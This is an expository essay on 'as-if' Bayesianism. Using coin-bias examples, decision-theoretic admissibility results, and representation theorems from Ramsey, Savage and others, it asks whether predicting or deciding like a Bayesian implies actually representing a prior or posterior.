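# As-if Bayesianism and whether predicting well amounts to representing a posterior

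## What does it mean to behave as if one were Bayesian?

Bayesian reasoning handles uncertainty by giving each hypothesis a probability between 0 and 1, revising those probabilities as evidence comes in, and using them to predict or decide. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century minister whose essay on it appeared in 1763, after his death. Pierre-Simon Laplace later gave it its first systematic treatment. It began as a theory of how people *should* reason, but over the past few decades cognitive scientists have also used it to describe how minds work. In *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), the philosopher Michael Rescorla counts perception, motor control and navigation among the successes of this approach.

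The term *as-if Bayesian* covers any system whose predictions or decisions match those of a Bayesian reasoner, even if nothing inside the system looks like a probability. The descriptive use raises a question that did not arise in the original theory, and people disagree about the answer: what else must be true for such a system to count as holding probabilities, or as reasoning with them?

### A coin with two possible biases

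A bag holds coins that all look alike. Half of them land heads with probability 0.7, and the other half with probability 0.3. Someone draws one coin and tosses it repeatedly, and before each toss a forecaster has to give the probability of heads.

There are two hypotheses, the 0.7 coin and the 0.3 coin. The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before the data, here 1/2 for each. Now the first two tosses land heads. The *likelihood* is the probability of those data under a hypothesis: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for the 0.7 coin and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for the 0.3 coin. (Likelihoods need not add up to 1, and these don't.) The *posterior* is the probability of a hypothesis after the data, and Bayes' theorem gives it:

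P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". The denominator is the probability of two heads before anyone knows which coin is being flipped, 1/2 × 0.49 + 1/2 × 0.09 = 0.29. So the posterior for the 0.7 coin is 0.245/0.29 = 49/58, about 0.845, and the posterior for the 0.3 coin is 9/58.

The forecaster can predict the next toss without deciding which coin was drawn. The *posterior predictive* is the probability of the next observation, averaged over the hypotheses with the posterior as weights. Here, the probability of heads is 0.7 × 49/58 + 0.3 × 9/58 = 37/58, or about 0.638. No coin in the bag has that bias. The forecast is below 0.7 because the coin might still be the 0.3 coin. If the third toss lands tails, the posterior for the 0.7 coin drops to 0.7 and the forecast to 0.58.

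Priors can greatly affect the posterior when they are unequal. In a standard example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a disease affects 2.5% of people, and a blood test gives the wrong result for 5% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it. A positive result is nineteen times as probable for someone with the disease as for someone without it. Yet the posterior probability of disease after a positive result is only about 0.33, because the disease is so rare.

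Computing a posterior is different from adopting it. Bayes' theorem relates the probabilities that a reasoner holds at a single moment, and any consistent set of probabilities satisfies it. *Conditionalization* is a policy for changing probabilities over time. A reasoner who follows it and learns E replaces the old probability of H with the old probability of H given E. Rescorla insists on the difference, since a reasoner could be consistent at every moment and still jump, after each observation, to an unrelated set of consistent probabilities. Scientists use "Bayes' rule" to mean the theorem, the policy, or a mixture of the two. A machine that updates by Bayes' rule computes the posterior with the theorem and then replaces the prior with it.

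### Three machines with the same forecasts

The *posterior machine* works the same way as the forecaster above. It stores a weight for each coin, and both weights start at 0.5. After each toss, it multiplies each weight by the probability that coin gives to the side that came up, then divides both products by their sum. One head changes the weights to 0.35 and 0.15, which become 0.7 and 0.3 after the division. After a second head, they are 49/58 and 9/58. To forecast the probability of heads, the machine multiplies the first weight by 0.7 and the second by 0.3, then adds the products.

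The *counting machine* stores a single whole number, d, which is heads minus tails. It adds 1 for a head and subtracts 1 for a tail. Its forecast comes from a fixed formula:

0.3 + 0.4 / (1 + (3/7)^d)

With d = 2 the power is 9/49, the fraction comes to about 0.338, and the forecast is 0.638 again.

The agreement follows from a little algebra. After h heads and t tails, the likelihood is 0.7^h × 0.3^t for the 0.7 coin and 0.3^h × 0.7^t for the 0.3 coin. Dividing the second by the first gives (3/7)^(h−t), which is (3/7)^d. With equal priors, the posterior for the 0.7 coin is 1/(1 + (3/7)^d). The forecast is 0.3 plus 0.4 times that posterior, because the coins' chances of heads differ by 0.4. The counting machine's designer did this algebra once, and the machine only evaluates the resulting formula.

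The *table machine* does no arithmetic on the tosses at all. It records the history so far, finds that history in a list, and outputs the forecast printed next to it. For histories of up to two tosses the list has seven rows:

| Tosses so far | Posterior machine's weight on the 0.7 coin | Counting machine's d | Forecast of all three machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| heads | 0.700 | 1 | 0.580 |
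| tails | 0.300 | −1 | 0.420 |
| heads, heads | 0.845 | 2 | 0.638 |
| heads, tails | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| tails, heads | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| tails, tails | 0.155 | −2 | 0.362 |

The table machine contains only the first and last columns. Somebody had to fill in the last column, perhaps by running a posterior machine beforehand. The table needs more rows to cover longer histories, and the machine can't make a forecast for any history longer than the longest one listed. Up to that length, we can't distinguish the three machines just by feeding in tosses and reading their forecasts.

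The counting machine needs so little memory because d is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning a summary of the data such that, once a reasoner knows it, learning the full data would not change the posterior, whatever the prior was. The algebra above proves that d is sufficient. The history affects the comparison between the two coins only through (3/7)^d, so two histories with the same d must lead to the same posterior.

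Two heads in a row and a run of 51 heads and 49 tails both have d = 2, so both give the 0.7 coin a posterior of 0.845. The long run looks more like the result of a fair coin, but the bag contains no fair coins. If a fair coin were added as a third hypothesis, heads minus tails would no longer be sufficient, and a machine would have to keep both counts. This is because two heads are about half as probable on the fair coin as on the 0.7 coin, while the long run is about 2,600 times as probable. A statistic is sufficient only relative to a set of hypotheses, and we can't tell from d alone which set that is.

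For the original bag, though, anyone who knows the two biases and the prior can work out the weight from d, or d from the weight, and both from the history that the table machine keeps. So the difference between the three machines cannot be that one has lost information that another retains.

### Matching, representing, inferring

It is easy to slide between three claims about a machine like these.

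In the weakest sense, a system is Bayesian if, for every history in some stated range, its forecast equals the posterior predictive for some prior and some set of likelihoods. This is what "as-if Bayesian" means, and an observer can check it, at least for finitely many histories, without examining the system's internals.

If the machine *represents the posterior* at a given moment, then it has a *credal state* at that moment, an inner state that assigns degrees of belief to hypotheses. In the example, this state would assign 0.845 to one coin and 0.155 to the other. A state that merely leads to the output 0.638 would not be enough to count as representing the posterior.

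To claim that the machine *infers* is to claim that, when evidence comes in, a process of the right kind produces its new credal state from the old one and the evidence. Rescorla's distinction between the theorem and the policy also applies here, because the fact that a machine's credal state is consistent now doesn't settle how the machine arrived at it.

Ordinary cases show that one of these claims can be true when another is false. A student who copies a colleague's forecasts matches the colleague's outputs perfectly, but may never have heard that there are two kinds of coin. A slip of paper with "0.845 for the 0.7 coin" written on it represents a posterior, at least to those who can read it, but the paper doesn't infer anything. A statistician who updates flawlessly and then misreads the last line of the calculation has inferred, but announces the wrong forecast. Evidence for one claim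 is therefore not automatically evidence for another. The difficult question is how much matching outputs can support the other two claims.

### Where "as if" comes from

The phrase became popular through economics. In 1948 Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage published a paper on choices that involve risk. They used *expected utility*, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, to explain why the same person will both buy insurance and gamble. They proposed a curve for the utility of wealth whose bends would make both purchases worthwhile. They also anticipated the objection that nobody consults such a curve before buying insurance. Chris Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, reproduces their answer. The hypothesis is that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utilities", and its validity depends only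 on whether it predicts the relevant choices accurately enough. For Friedman and Savage, its validity doesn't depend on what people think they are doing or on anything psychologists might discover about their mental processes.

Friedman and Savage compared a person making choices to an expert billiard player, and Friedman used the comparison again in a 1953 essay. We can predict the player's shots by supposing that he knows the equations of motion, measures the angles by eye and solves the equations instantly. No one believes he actually does this. The prediction works because a player who couldn't reach much the same result some other way wouldn't be an expert. Friedman also gives the example of leaves on a tree, which are positioned as if each were trying to get as much sunlight as it could, given the positions of its neighbours.

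Nobody thinks a leaf calculates, but it is reasonable to ask what happens between a billiard player seeing the table and moving the cue. The answer might involve something like estimates of angles. The as-if claim has the same form in both examples because it was designed to leave open how the behavior is produced.

Behaviour can refute the claim, however. Starmer recounts an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people chose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred one that would certainly save 200 people to one with a 1/3 chance of saving everyone. When the same programmes were described in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the certain option, in which 400 people would die. If people had behaved as if they were comparing expected utilities, the wording would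 not have affected their choices.

A second line of thought comes from the study of perception and starts from the opposite attitude to internal processes. The nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz held that the mind arrives at a coherent picture of the world by "unconscious inferences" from its sensations. (Helmholtz often gets the credit for this idea, but Ibn al-Haytham had it more than 800 years earlier, according to an entry on vision in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* quotes one of his examples. If you touch a table with two fingers and feel a grain of sand under each, you take there to be two grains. If you hold the fingers together with one grain between them, the same two nerves may deliver the same sensations, yet you take there to be one. Helmholtz argued that the difference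 comes from what you know about the position of your fingers.

According to *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology*, Helmholtz regarded unconscious inferences as actual psychological and physiological operations, open to empirical study like any others, and did not mean that people merely perceive *as if* they inferred. The physiologist Ewald Hering disagreed, although both accepted the experimental findings on how two retinal images yield a single scene. Helmholtz explained the findings by inferences that a child's brain learns to make, and Hering by an inborn, automatic mechanism. The findings on what people see did not settle whether seeing involved inference.

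Bayesian psychologists have made Helmholtz's proposal quantitative. Shading, for instance, is ambiguous because a bump lit from above and a hollow lit from below can produce the same image. On the Bayesian account that Rescorla describes, the visual system has a prior that favours light from overhead, combines it with the likelihood of the shading under each shape, and arrives at a posterior that favours the bump. One can read this account as a description of inner operations, as Helmholtz would have, or as a compact way to predict what people see, as Friedman would have. These are roughly the positions that philosophers now call realism and instrumentalism.

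### Marr's levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that to understand an information-processing system, we should describe it at three levels. The *computational* level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute for the task. The *algorithmic* level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The *implementational* level covers what physically carries out those steps.

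At the computational level, the three coin machines have the same description as long as the histories stay within the table's range. Each maps a sequence of tosses to the posterior predictive, which is the right thing to compute because the bag contains those two kinds of coin in equal numbers. At the algorithmic level, they have little in common. One multiplies and rescales weights, another moves a counter and evaluates a formula, and the table machine searches a list. The implementational level can vary independently of the algorithm. An engineer could build all three machines from the same chips, or build one counting machine with transistors and another with beads on a wire.

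Bayesian models in cognitive science usually describe only what a system computes, which is the top of Marr's three levels. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, they do not describe the algorithms or neural processes that turn priors into posteriors, and some critics conclude that they therefore explain very little. Matching a Bayesian model's outputs is also a fact about what a system computes, whereas claims about representation and inference belong one level down, where the coin machines differ.

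The implementational level matters to those claims too, because a physical state does not by itself determine what it represents. Two beads pushed to the right-hand end of a wire might stand for d = 2, and so indirectly for a posterior of 49/58, but they might equally stand for the score in a game, or for nothing. Before anyone can say which algorithm a physical system is running, something has to fix which of its states stand for which numbers.

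## Do good decisions prove that a prior exists?

Two families of theorems seem to support the idea that a system that decides well enough must have a prior, however it works inside. The statistician Abraham Wald founded the first in the 1940s. It concerns ways of deciding that nobody can improve for one state of the world without making them worse for another. Under certain conditions, each of these is what a reasoner with some prior would choose. The second family goes back to a 1926 essay by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1954 book by Savage, Friedman's co-author. It recovers a set of probabilities from a person's preferences if those preferences are orderly enough.

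### One toss, one guess

Someone draws a coin from the bag, tosses it once, and asks a system to guess which kind of coin it is. The loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. A *decision rule* assigns a guess to each possible result of the toss. The *risk* of a rule is its expected loss when a given hypothesis is true, which here is the probability of a wrong guess. Each rule therefore has two risks, one for each kind of coin.

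| Rule | Risk if it is the 0.7 coin | Risk if it is the 0.3 coin | Average risk if the 0.7 coin has prior q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the 0.7 coin | 0 | 1 | 1 − q |
| Always guess the 0.3 coin | 1 | 0 | q |
| Follow the toss (heads: 0.7 coin, tails: 0.3 coin) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Oppose the toss | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

One rule *dominates* another if its risk is no higher under any hypothesis and lower under at least one. A rule that no other rule dominates is *admissible*. Following the toss dominates opposing it. The two constant guesses are admissible, though they look foolish, because each is always right about one of the coins and no other rule is always right about that coin.

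None of these definitions involves a prior. A prior is needed only to average a rule's two risks, as in the last column. A rule is *Bayes-optimal* for a prior if no rule has a lower average risk under that prior. Following the toss has an average risk of 0.3 whatever q is, so it is Bayes-optimal when q and 1 − q are both at least 0.3, which is true for every q from 0.3 to 0.7.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.7 or 0.3. A wire could guess which by connecting a switch that closes on heads to a lamp that means "0.7 coin" when lit and "0.3 coin" when dark. After a head, a reasoner who gave the 0.7 coin a prior of 0.3 has a posterior of 0.5 for it, and a reasoner who gave it a prior of 0.7 has a posterior of about 0.845. The wire's guesses match those of both reasoners and of everyone with a prior in between, and nothing about the wire gives us a reason to assign it one of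 their posteriors rather than another.

### Where the prior comes from

A graph helps show why some prior can always be found. Each rule is a point, with its risk under the 0.7 coin on the horizontal axis and its risk under the 0.3 coin on the vertical axis. Rules may also use chance. If a system tosses a separate fair coin to choose between two rules, its risks are the averages of theirs, so its point lies halfway along the line joining them. The rules therefore fill a *convex* region, one without dents or holes. In the example, the region is a rhombus with the table's four rules at its corners.

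Lower risk is better, so the admissible rules lie on the two edges nearest the origin, from (0, 1) to (0.3, 0.3) and from there to (1, 0). Because the region is convex, a straight line can pass through any point on those edges and leave the whole region on one side. For some pair of weights, all points on this line have the same weighted sum of the two risks, and no rule has a smaller sum. If the weights are scaled to add up to 1, they are a prior, and the rule at that point is Bayes-optimal for it.

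Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, give the argument for any finite number of hypotheses, with a hyperplane in place of the line. To rule out negative weights, they enlarge the region to include every point at least as bad as some rule under every hypothesis, and take a hyperplane that supports the enlarged region. If one weight were negative, moving from the chosen point towards higher risk under that hypothesis would lower the weighted sum. But the enlarged region contains those worse points, and no point in it can have a lower sum. So all the weights are zero or positive, and dividing them by their total gives a prior.

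The prior in this proof is the slope of a line, and it depends on which alternatives to the rule exist and what risks they have. The proof holds regardless of how the rule produces its guesses.

The wire matches so many priors because its point is a corner, and a line can pivot around a corner without cutting into the region. Along an edge, only one tilt works. A system on an edge might toss a spare fair coin and, depending on the result, either do what the wire does or guess the 0.7 coin regardless. Its risks are 0.15 and 0.65, and it is Bayes-optimal only for a prior of exactly 0.7. It would be odd to conclude that this system has a sharp opinion where the wire has a vague one, since the only thing it adds to the wire is a source of randomness.

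The converse also holds if the prior gives every hypothesis a positive probability. Any rule with the lowest average risk under such a prior is admissible, because a rule that dominated it would have a lower average still. A prior that gives some hypothesis zero probability can make an inadmissible rule Bayes-optimal. Suppose one kind of coin has two heads, and a reasoner is certain of having drawn it. Guessing "two-headed" even after a tail is then Bayes-optimal, because the reasoner gives tails no chance of occurring. But a rule that switches its guess after a tail would dominate it.

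### When no prior fits

With finitely many hypotheses and finite risks, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior. With infinitely many hypotheses, this result needs further conditions. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models*, prove a version for sets of hypotheses that are *compact*, which for a range of numbers means bounded and including its endpoints. They also assume that each rule's risk varies continuously with the hypothesis and that the region of risks includes its lower boundary.

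In a standard counterexample, a system sees one number x, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, and has to estimate the distribution's mean. The mean could be any number, and the loss is the squared error. Reporting x itself is admissible, but it is not Bayes-optimal for any prior. If the prior is a normal distribution around zero with variance v, the best estimate is x multiplied by v/(v + 1), which is closer to zero than x. With v = 99, it is 0.99x. As v grows, the estimate approaches x, so reporting x is a *limit* of Bayes-optimal rules. It corresponds to a uniform prior over the entire number line, which is not a probability distribution because its total cannot be 1. Statisticians call such a prior *improper*.

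But a rule can be a limit of Bayes-optimal rules without being good. Suppose x is a list of three or more independent observations, each with its own unknown mean. Reporting the observations as estimates of the means is such a limit, but the James–Stein estimator dominates it by pulling the observations towards zero. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi use the inadmissibility of this obvious estimate to show how hard it is to tell whether a rule is admissible. The James–Stein estimator is also inadmissible.

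Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, restore the link between admissibility and priors by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Among rules with finite risks, a rule has no rival that beats it by a fixed amount under every hypothesis exactly when its average risk, for some such prior, is within an infinitesimal of the best possible. Because these probabilities lie outside the ordinary number system, the priors are hard to take literally as a guide to what a system believes.

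Polson and Zantedeschi point out that a rule can be admissible at every sample size without being Bayesian under one prior throughout. Suppose a system always guesses the 0.7 coin after one toss and always guesses the 0.3 coin after two. Each of these rules is admissible for its own number of tosses. The first is Bayes-optimal only if the prior for the 0.7 coin is at least 0.7, while the second requires a prior of at most 0.155, since it guesses the 0.3 coin even after two heads. No single prior makes both optimal, so admissibility at each sample size doesn't imply that the system behaves as if it were updating a posterior.

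Whether a rule is optimal also depends on the loss function, because the average risk multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the loss under that hypothesis, and only the product matters. Suppose wrongly guessing "0.7 coin" has a loss of 9 and the opposite mistake has a loss of 1. A reasoner with a prior of 0.9 for the 0.7 coin then gives its two risks equal weights, 0.9 × 1 and 0.1 × 9, so it follows the toss, just like a reasoner with even odds and equal losses. An observer who sees only the guesses can't tell whether the reasoner is confident and has unequal losses or is uncertain and has equal ones.

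### A natural forecast that another forecast dominates

Wald's theorem is informative because it excludes some natural rules. For a coin with unknown bias, the obvious forecast for the probability of heads after S heads in n tosses is S/n. Under *log loss*, a forecast's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. After one head in one toss, S/n gives heads probability 1, so the log loss is infinite if the next toss is a tail. For any bias strictly between 0 and 1, there is some chance that the first n tosses all land the same way and the next one doesn't, so the expected loss of S/n is infinite at every sample size.

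Polson and Zantedeschi compare S/n, the fraction of heads in n flips, with the forecast (S + 1/2)/(n + 1). The second forecast is the posterior predictive for a prior spread over all possible biases, with somewhat more weight near 0 and 1. It is 0.75 after one head and never reaches 0 or 1, so its expected loss is finite. That loss is lower than the expected loss of S/n for every bias strictly between 0 and 1.

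S/n does pass a different test of good sense, because its next forecast will equal its current one on average if the current one is right. If it forecasts 0.6 after ten tosses, and the probability of heads on the next toss really is 0.6, then its expected forecast after the eleventh toss is also 0.6. A Bayesian's forecasts have this property too, under the Bayesian's own probabilities. So a forecaster can be self-consistent in this way and still do worse than another whatever the coin's bias is. However, this proof that S/n is inadmissible relies on an infinite penalty, so it doesn't work with a bounded loss.

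### Ryabko's theorem for sequences

Wald's theorem concerns a single decision, whereas the coin machines forecast every toss in a sequence. In *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, Ryabko (2016) proves a counterpart for sequences. The theorem assumes that the observations come from a finite alphabet and that the process generating them belongs to a given set, which can be any set of processes. It measures a predictor by how much more log loss per observation it incurs, in the long run, than a predictor that knows the true process. For every predictor, there is a Bayesian mixture that does at least as well on every process in the set. The mixture gives positive prior weights to a countable list of processes from the set and forecasts with the posterior predictive.

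A later result covers finite data. In *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2019), Ryabko shows that some mixture's total loss after n observations exceeds the original predictor's by at most 8 log n, plus a much smaller term. The bound on the average excess loss per observation therefore approaches zero as n grows.

These results support only limited conclusions. Where its conditions hold, Wald's theorem implies that an admissible rule is optimal for some prior. Ryabko's theorem implies only that some Bayesian predictor performs as well as the given one. The two predictors may give different forecasts and work in entirely different ways.

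In one of Ryabko's examples, the set contains a process for every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s in which a third of the entries are 1s in the long run, and each process produces its sequence with certainty. A predictor that always gives 1 a probability of 1/3 loses about 0.918 bits per observation, and no predictor can guarantee a smaller loss. Ryabko shows how to match this loss with a mixture over countably many of the sequences. The mixture eliminates a sequence as soon as an observation contradicts it. The theorem thus pairs the constant predictor, which has no hypotheses and learns nothing, with a Bayesian predictor that learns by eliminating hypotheses.

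Long-run loss is also a poor guide to *which* prior a system might have. Suppose a forecaster gives the 0.7 coin a prior of only 1/1000, and the coin is in fact the 0.7 coin. The forecaster's mixture gives every sequence at least 1/1000 of the probability that the 0.7 coin gives it, so the total extra loss is at most about 10 bits, however long the tossing goes on, and the average extra loss per toss goes to zero. By the same reasoning, if even the best predictor for a larger set of processes has a positive worst-case long-run loss, then no predictor for that set is admissible by this standard. Mixing any predictor half and half with a process on which it does badly removes the long-run loss on that process and adds at most one bit of total loss on any other.

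The guarantee also requires the process that generates the data to be in the set. When it may lie outside, the natural goal is to predict as well as the best process in the set. Ryabko describes a set for which some predictor achieves this in the long run on all data, while every Bayesian mixture over the set falls short by a fixed amount per observation on some data. In that case, good prediction is not evidence that a mixture over the set could have predicted as well.

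### From preferences to probabilities

Ramsey and Savage tried to recover both probabilities and values from a person's preferences, without starting from a known loss function. Doing so requires evidence from far more behaviour than one decision rule for one problem.

Ramsey's method begins with a proposition N that the person doesn't care about for its own sake. If the person prefers prize A to prize B, but is indifferent between "A if N is true, B if not" and "B if N is true, A if not", then N must have a probability of 1/2 for that person. If the person is also indifferent between a third prize and a gamble on N with prizes A and B, the third prize has a value halfway between the values of A and B. Repeating this step produces a scale of values. Suppose the person is indifferent between a certain prize valued at 84.5 on that scale and a gamble that gives a prize valued at 100 if the drawn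 coin is the 0.7 coin and a prize valued at 0 otherwise. The person's degree of belief that the drawn coin is the 0.7 coin is then 0.845.

In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Bradley (2004) distinguishes measuring degrees of belief from justifying claims about what rational ones are like, and warns against confusing the two. Ramsey's procedure is clearly a way to measure them. Like any measuring procedure, it relies on a theory of the instrument, in this case that people choose by expected utility. Ramsey never worked out all the details, and compared doing so to calculating a result to seven decimal places when it was accurate to only two.

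Savage gave a complete system. An *act* assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world, and the person ranks all acts. The axioms require, among other things, that the person can compare any two acts, that the ranking is transitive (someone who prefers f to g and g to h also prefers f to h), and that states in which two acts have the same consequence don't affect the choice between them. There are also technical axioms, which in Savage's version require infinitely many states. If the ranking obeys all of them, there is a probability function p and a utility function u such that the person weakly prefers act f to act g exactly when

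Σ p(E) u(f in E) ≥ Σ p(E) u(g in E)

where E runs over events that are fine-grained enough for each act to have a single consequence in each. The function p is unique, and u is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale.

Savage's theorem is a big improvement on Wald's because it yields exactly one prior for a person with the rich set of preferences it requires. It doesn't apply to a wire that follows one toss, because the wire has no ranking of acts, so the wire still matches a whole range of priors. But the person's prior is unique only among representations that multiply probabilities by utilities and add up the products, with utilities that don't depend on which state is actual.

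### The same preferences with different beliefs

In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed what happens when the expected-utility form is relaxed. The draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives a version with concrete numbers, in which b = 9p + 1 replaces each probability p, so degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. After two heads, b is about 8.6 for the 0.7 coin and 2.4 for the 0.3 coin. These numbers add up to 11, although certainty is only 10, so they are not probabilities on any scale. The rule for valuing acts also changes. Each event contributes b times the utility of the consequence, minus that utility once, and the value of the act is the sum of these contributions. This sum is always nine times the expected utility, so it ranks all acts in the same order. No choice could therefore distinguish someone who maximises expected utility with p from someone who maximises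 Zynda's sum with b.

Alan Hájek argues that b is a rival to p because it violates the axioms of probability, an answer he calls "flat-footed". *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues against this that a credence is a state of a person, and that p and b are two ways of putting numbers on it, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two ways of putting numbers on a room's temperature. On this view, 9p + 1 and even 10 to the power p can describe the same credal state as p, as long as the rule for combining beliefs with utilities changes to match.

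The paper also gives an example that is not just a change of scale. If c is any probability function that is positive wherever p is, multiplying the utility of each consequence in each state by p/c for that state gives every act the same expected utility under c as it had under p. Someone who assigns probability 0.845 to the 0.7 coin and values prizes normally will therefore make the same choices as someone who assigns it 0.5 but values prizes 1.69 times as much if the coin is the 0.7 coin and 0.31 times as much if it isn't. Their choices match even though only the first person thinks one coin is likelier than the other. This is the same trade-off between prior and loss, and it remains even with Savage's much larger collection of choices. His framework excludes the second person by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state.

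### From being representable to having beliefs

Even if we grant the standard form, the fact that certain probabilities fit a person's preferences does not by itself show that the person has those degrees of belief. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, observe that we can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but nobody takes this to show that the machine is a human teller.

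In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences among acts unchanged. He now wants to endanger Irene Adler and is confident that a certain plan would do so, but he still prefers a plan that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities as before the blow, which no longer match his beliefs. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, makes the same point, that the theorems give no indication that the function constructed from preferences must match the person's degrees of belief.

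Meacham and Weisberg ask what kind of extra premise could close the gap. It might be an empirical claim that people's preferences obey the axioms and that the resulting numbers describe their beliefs. The evidence is against the first part of that claim. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain 1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. If u is a person's utility function, the first choice implies that 0.11 u(1 million) is greater than 0.10 u(5 million) + 0.01 u(0), and the second implies the opposite, so no utility function allows both.

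A more modest premise is that people come close to obeying the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories, such as cumulative prospect theory, come closer, and that a loose approximation no longer gives the exact definition of degrees of belief that made the theorems attractive. A still weaker claim would describe only how people would be if they obeyed the axioms. But these hypothetical people could obey the axioms in many ways, and some of them would have different beliefs and choose by a different rule.

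The remaining option is to define "degree of belief" as whatever number the theorem assigns. A definition can't be false, but under this one most people have no degrees of belief, because their preferences violate the axioms. There would also be no point in telling people that they ought to maximise expected utility, because anyone who has degrees of belief would do so by definition.

I find the Holmes case less decisive than the other objections because it assumes that beliefs can be completely separate from preferences, which the other side denies.

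Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this reply. They say that anyone who rules the case out is adding the kind of assumption that the theorem doesn't supply.

### The monk and the interpreter

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek offered a simpler case in 2007, that of a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes. He still looks at the sky and thinks that it will probably rain. Because he values all outcomes equally, every act has the same expected utility whatever the probabilities are, so every probability function fits his preferences equally well. If preferences fixed beliefs, the monk would have no particular beliefs, but he seems to have some.

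*Interpretivists* reject the picture behind these objections. They hold that having a credence of 0.845 just *is* being someone to whom the best overall interpretation ascribes that credence, so there is no further fact about a person's credences that this interpretation could get wrong. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a related view. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes and wants. The beliefs and desires the interpreter ascribes have to make sense of what Karl does and be reasonable for someone with his history and evidence.

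The second requirement rules out many interpretations. Suppose Karl knows what is in the bag and has just seen two heads. An interpreter could ascribe to him a credence of 0.5 in the 0.7 coin and a peculiar tendency to value money more when that coin is in play. But a credence of 0.845 and ordinary tastes fit his evidence much better. The cash machine is not a serious problem either. A tireless teller would leave the building in a fire and the machine would not, so the interpretation fails once we consider behaviour other than serving customers. And since the best interpretation need not be perfect, Karl can have credences and still choose badly, so it can still make sense to advise him.

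The monk is a harder case. An interpreter can appeal to what the monk has seen, what he would say, or how he would choose if he began to care about getting wet. Appealing to these hypothetical choices is risky, because whatever made him care might also change his beliefs. But his evidence and his sincere reports are facts about him, so an interpreter may use them.

This is a reasonable defence of interpretivism, but it gives up the idea that good decisions are enough to prove that a prior exists. Karl's evidence, his surroundings and a standard of reasonableness single out 0.845 from its rivals, and none of these appears in Savage's axioms. Interpretivism also doesn't support ascribing a prior to the wire, because the best account of the wire is that it conducts electricity, and adding a prior would not help us predict the lamp's behaviour.

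### What "some prior exists" licenses

If a rule is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives every hypothesis some probability, no other rule does better under one hypothesis without doing worse under another. This guarantee is useful to anyone choosing a rule, and it holds whether the wire or the statistician implements it. An observer may also use the prior to summarize the system's choices in this particular problem.

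Extending the shorthand to a new problem takes more than the theorem. Keep the bag and the single toss, but let wrongly guessing "0.7 coin" cost 9 instead of 1. Every reasoner with a prior between 0.3 and 0.7 would now stop following the toss and always guess the 0.3 coin. The wire would carry on as before. So although each of those priors fits the wire's behaviour in the original problem, none of them predicts what it does in the new one. (Failing to switch doesn't prove that a system has no prior, since it may simply not have registered the new stakes.)

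If a system does respond to stakes, an observer can learn more by gradually raising the penalty for that mistake from 1. A reasoner with a prior of 1/2 stops following the toss when the penalty passes 7/3, or about 2.3, and a reasoner with a prior of 0.7 stops at 49/9, or about 5.4. An observer who knows what the system stands to lose can therefore use the switching point to calculate the prior that fits its choices. This is a small version of Ramsey's method of measurement, and it gives a specific number, rather than the range obtained for the wire. But it takes many choices, and the number describes a pattern in those choices that a credal state might or might not produce. Forecasts are more informative than guesses because each one is already a probability, though how much of a posterior they determine depends on which hypotheses they average over.

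## How much of a posterior do predictions determine?

After two heads, all three coin machines forecast heads with probability 0.638. A reasoner with a posterior of 0.845 for the 0.7 coin would make this forecast. So would a reasoner who is certain that the coin's bias is 0.638, and one who gives a two-headed coin a probability of 0.638 and a two-tailed coin the rest. If the next toss lands tails, the three reasoners will then forecast a probability of heads of 0.58, 0.638 and 0, respectively.

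A *forecasting rule* gives a forecast for every possible history, including those that never occur. It determines far more than any single forecast does, and in an important special case it determines an entire posterior.

### From a forecasting rule to a prior

We can work out the probability of any finite sequence by multiplying one-step forecasts. The coin machines give heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss and 0.58 after one head, and they give tails a probability of 0.362 after two heads, so the sequence heads, heads, tails has a probability of 0.5 × 0.58 × 0.362 = 0.105. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem extends this method to infinite sequences. Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2022), in *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning*, use the theorem to justify choosing forecasts directly, without a prior. However a forecaster chooses them, the forecasts for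 all histories determine exactly one probability distribution over infinite sequences.

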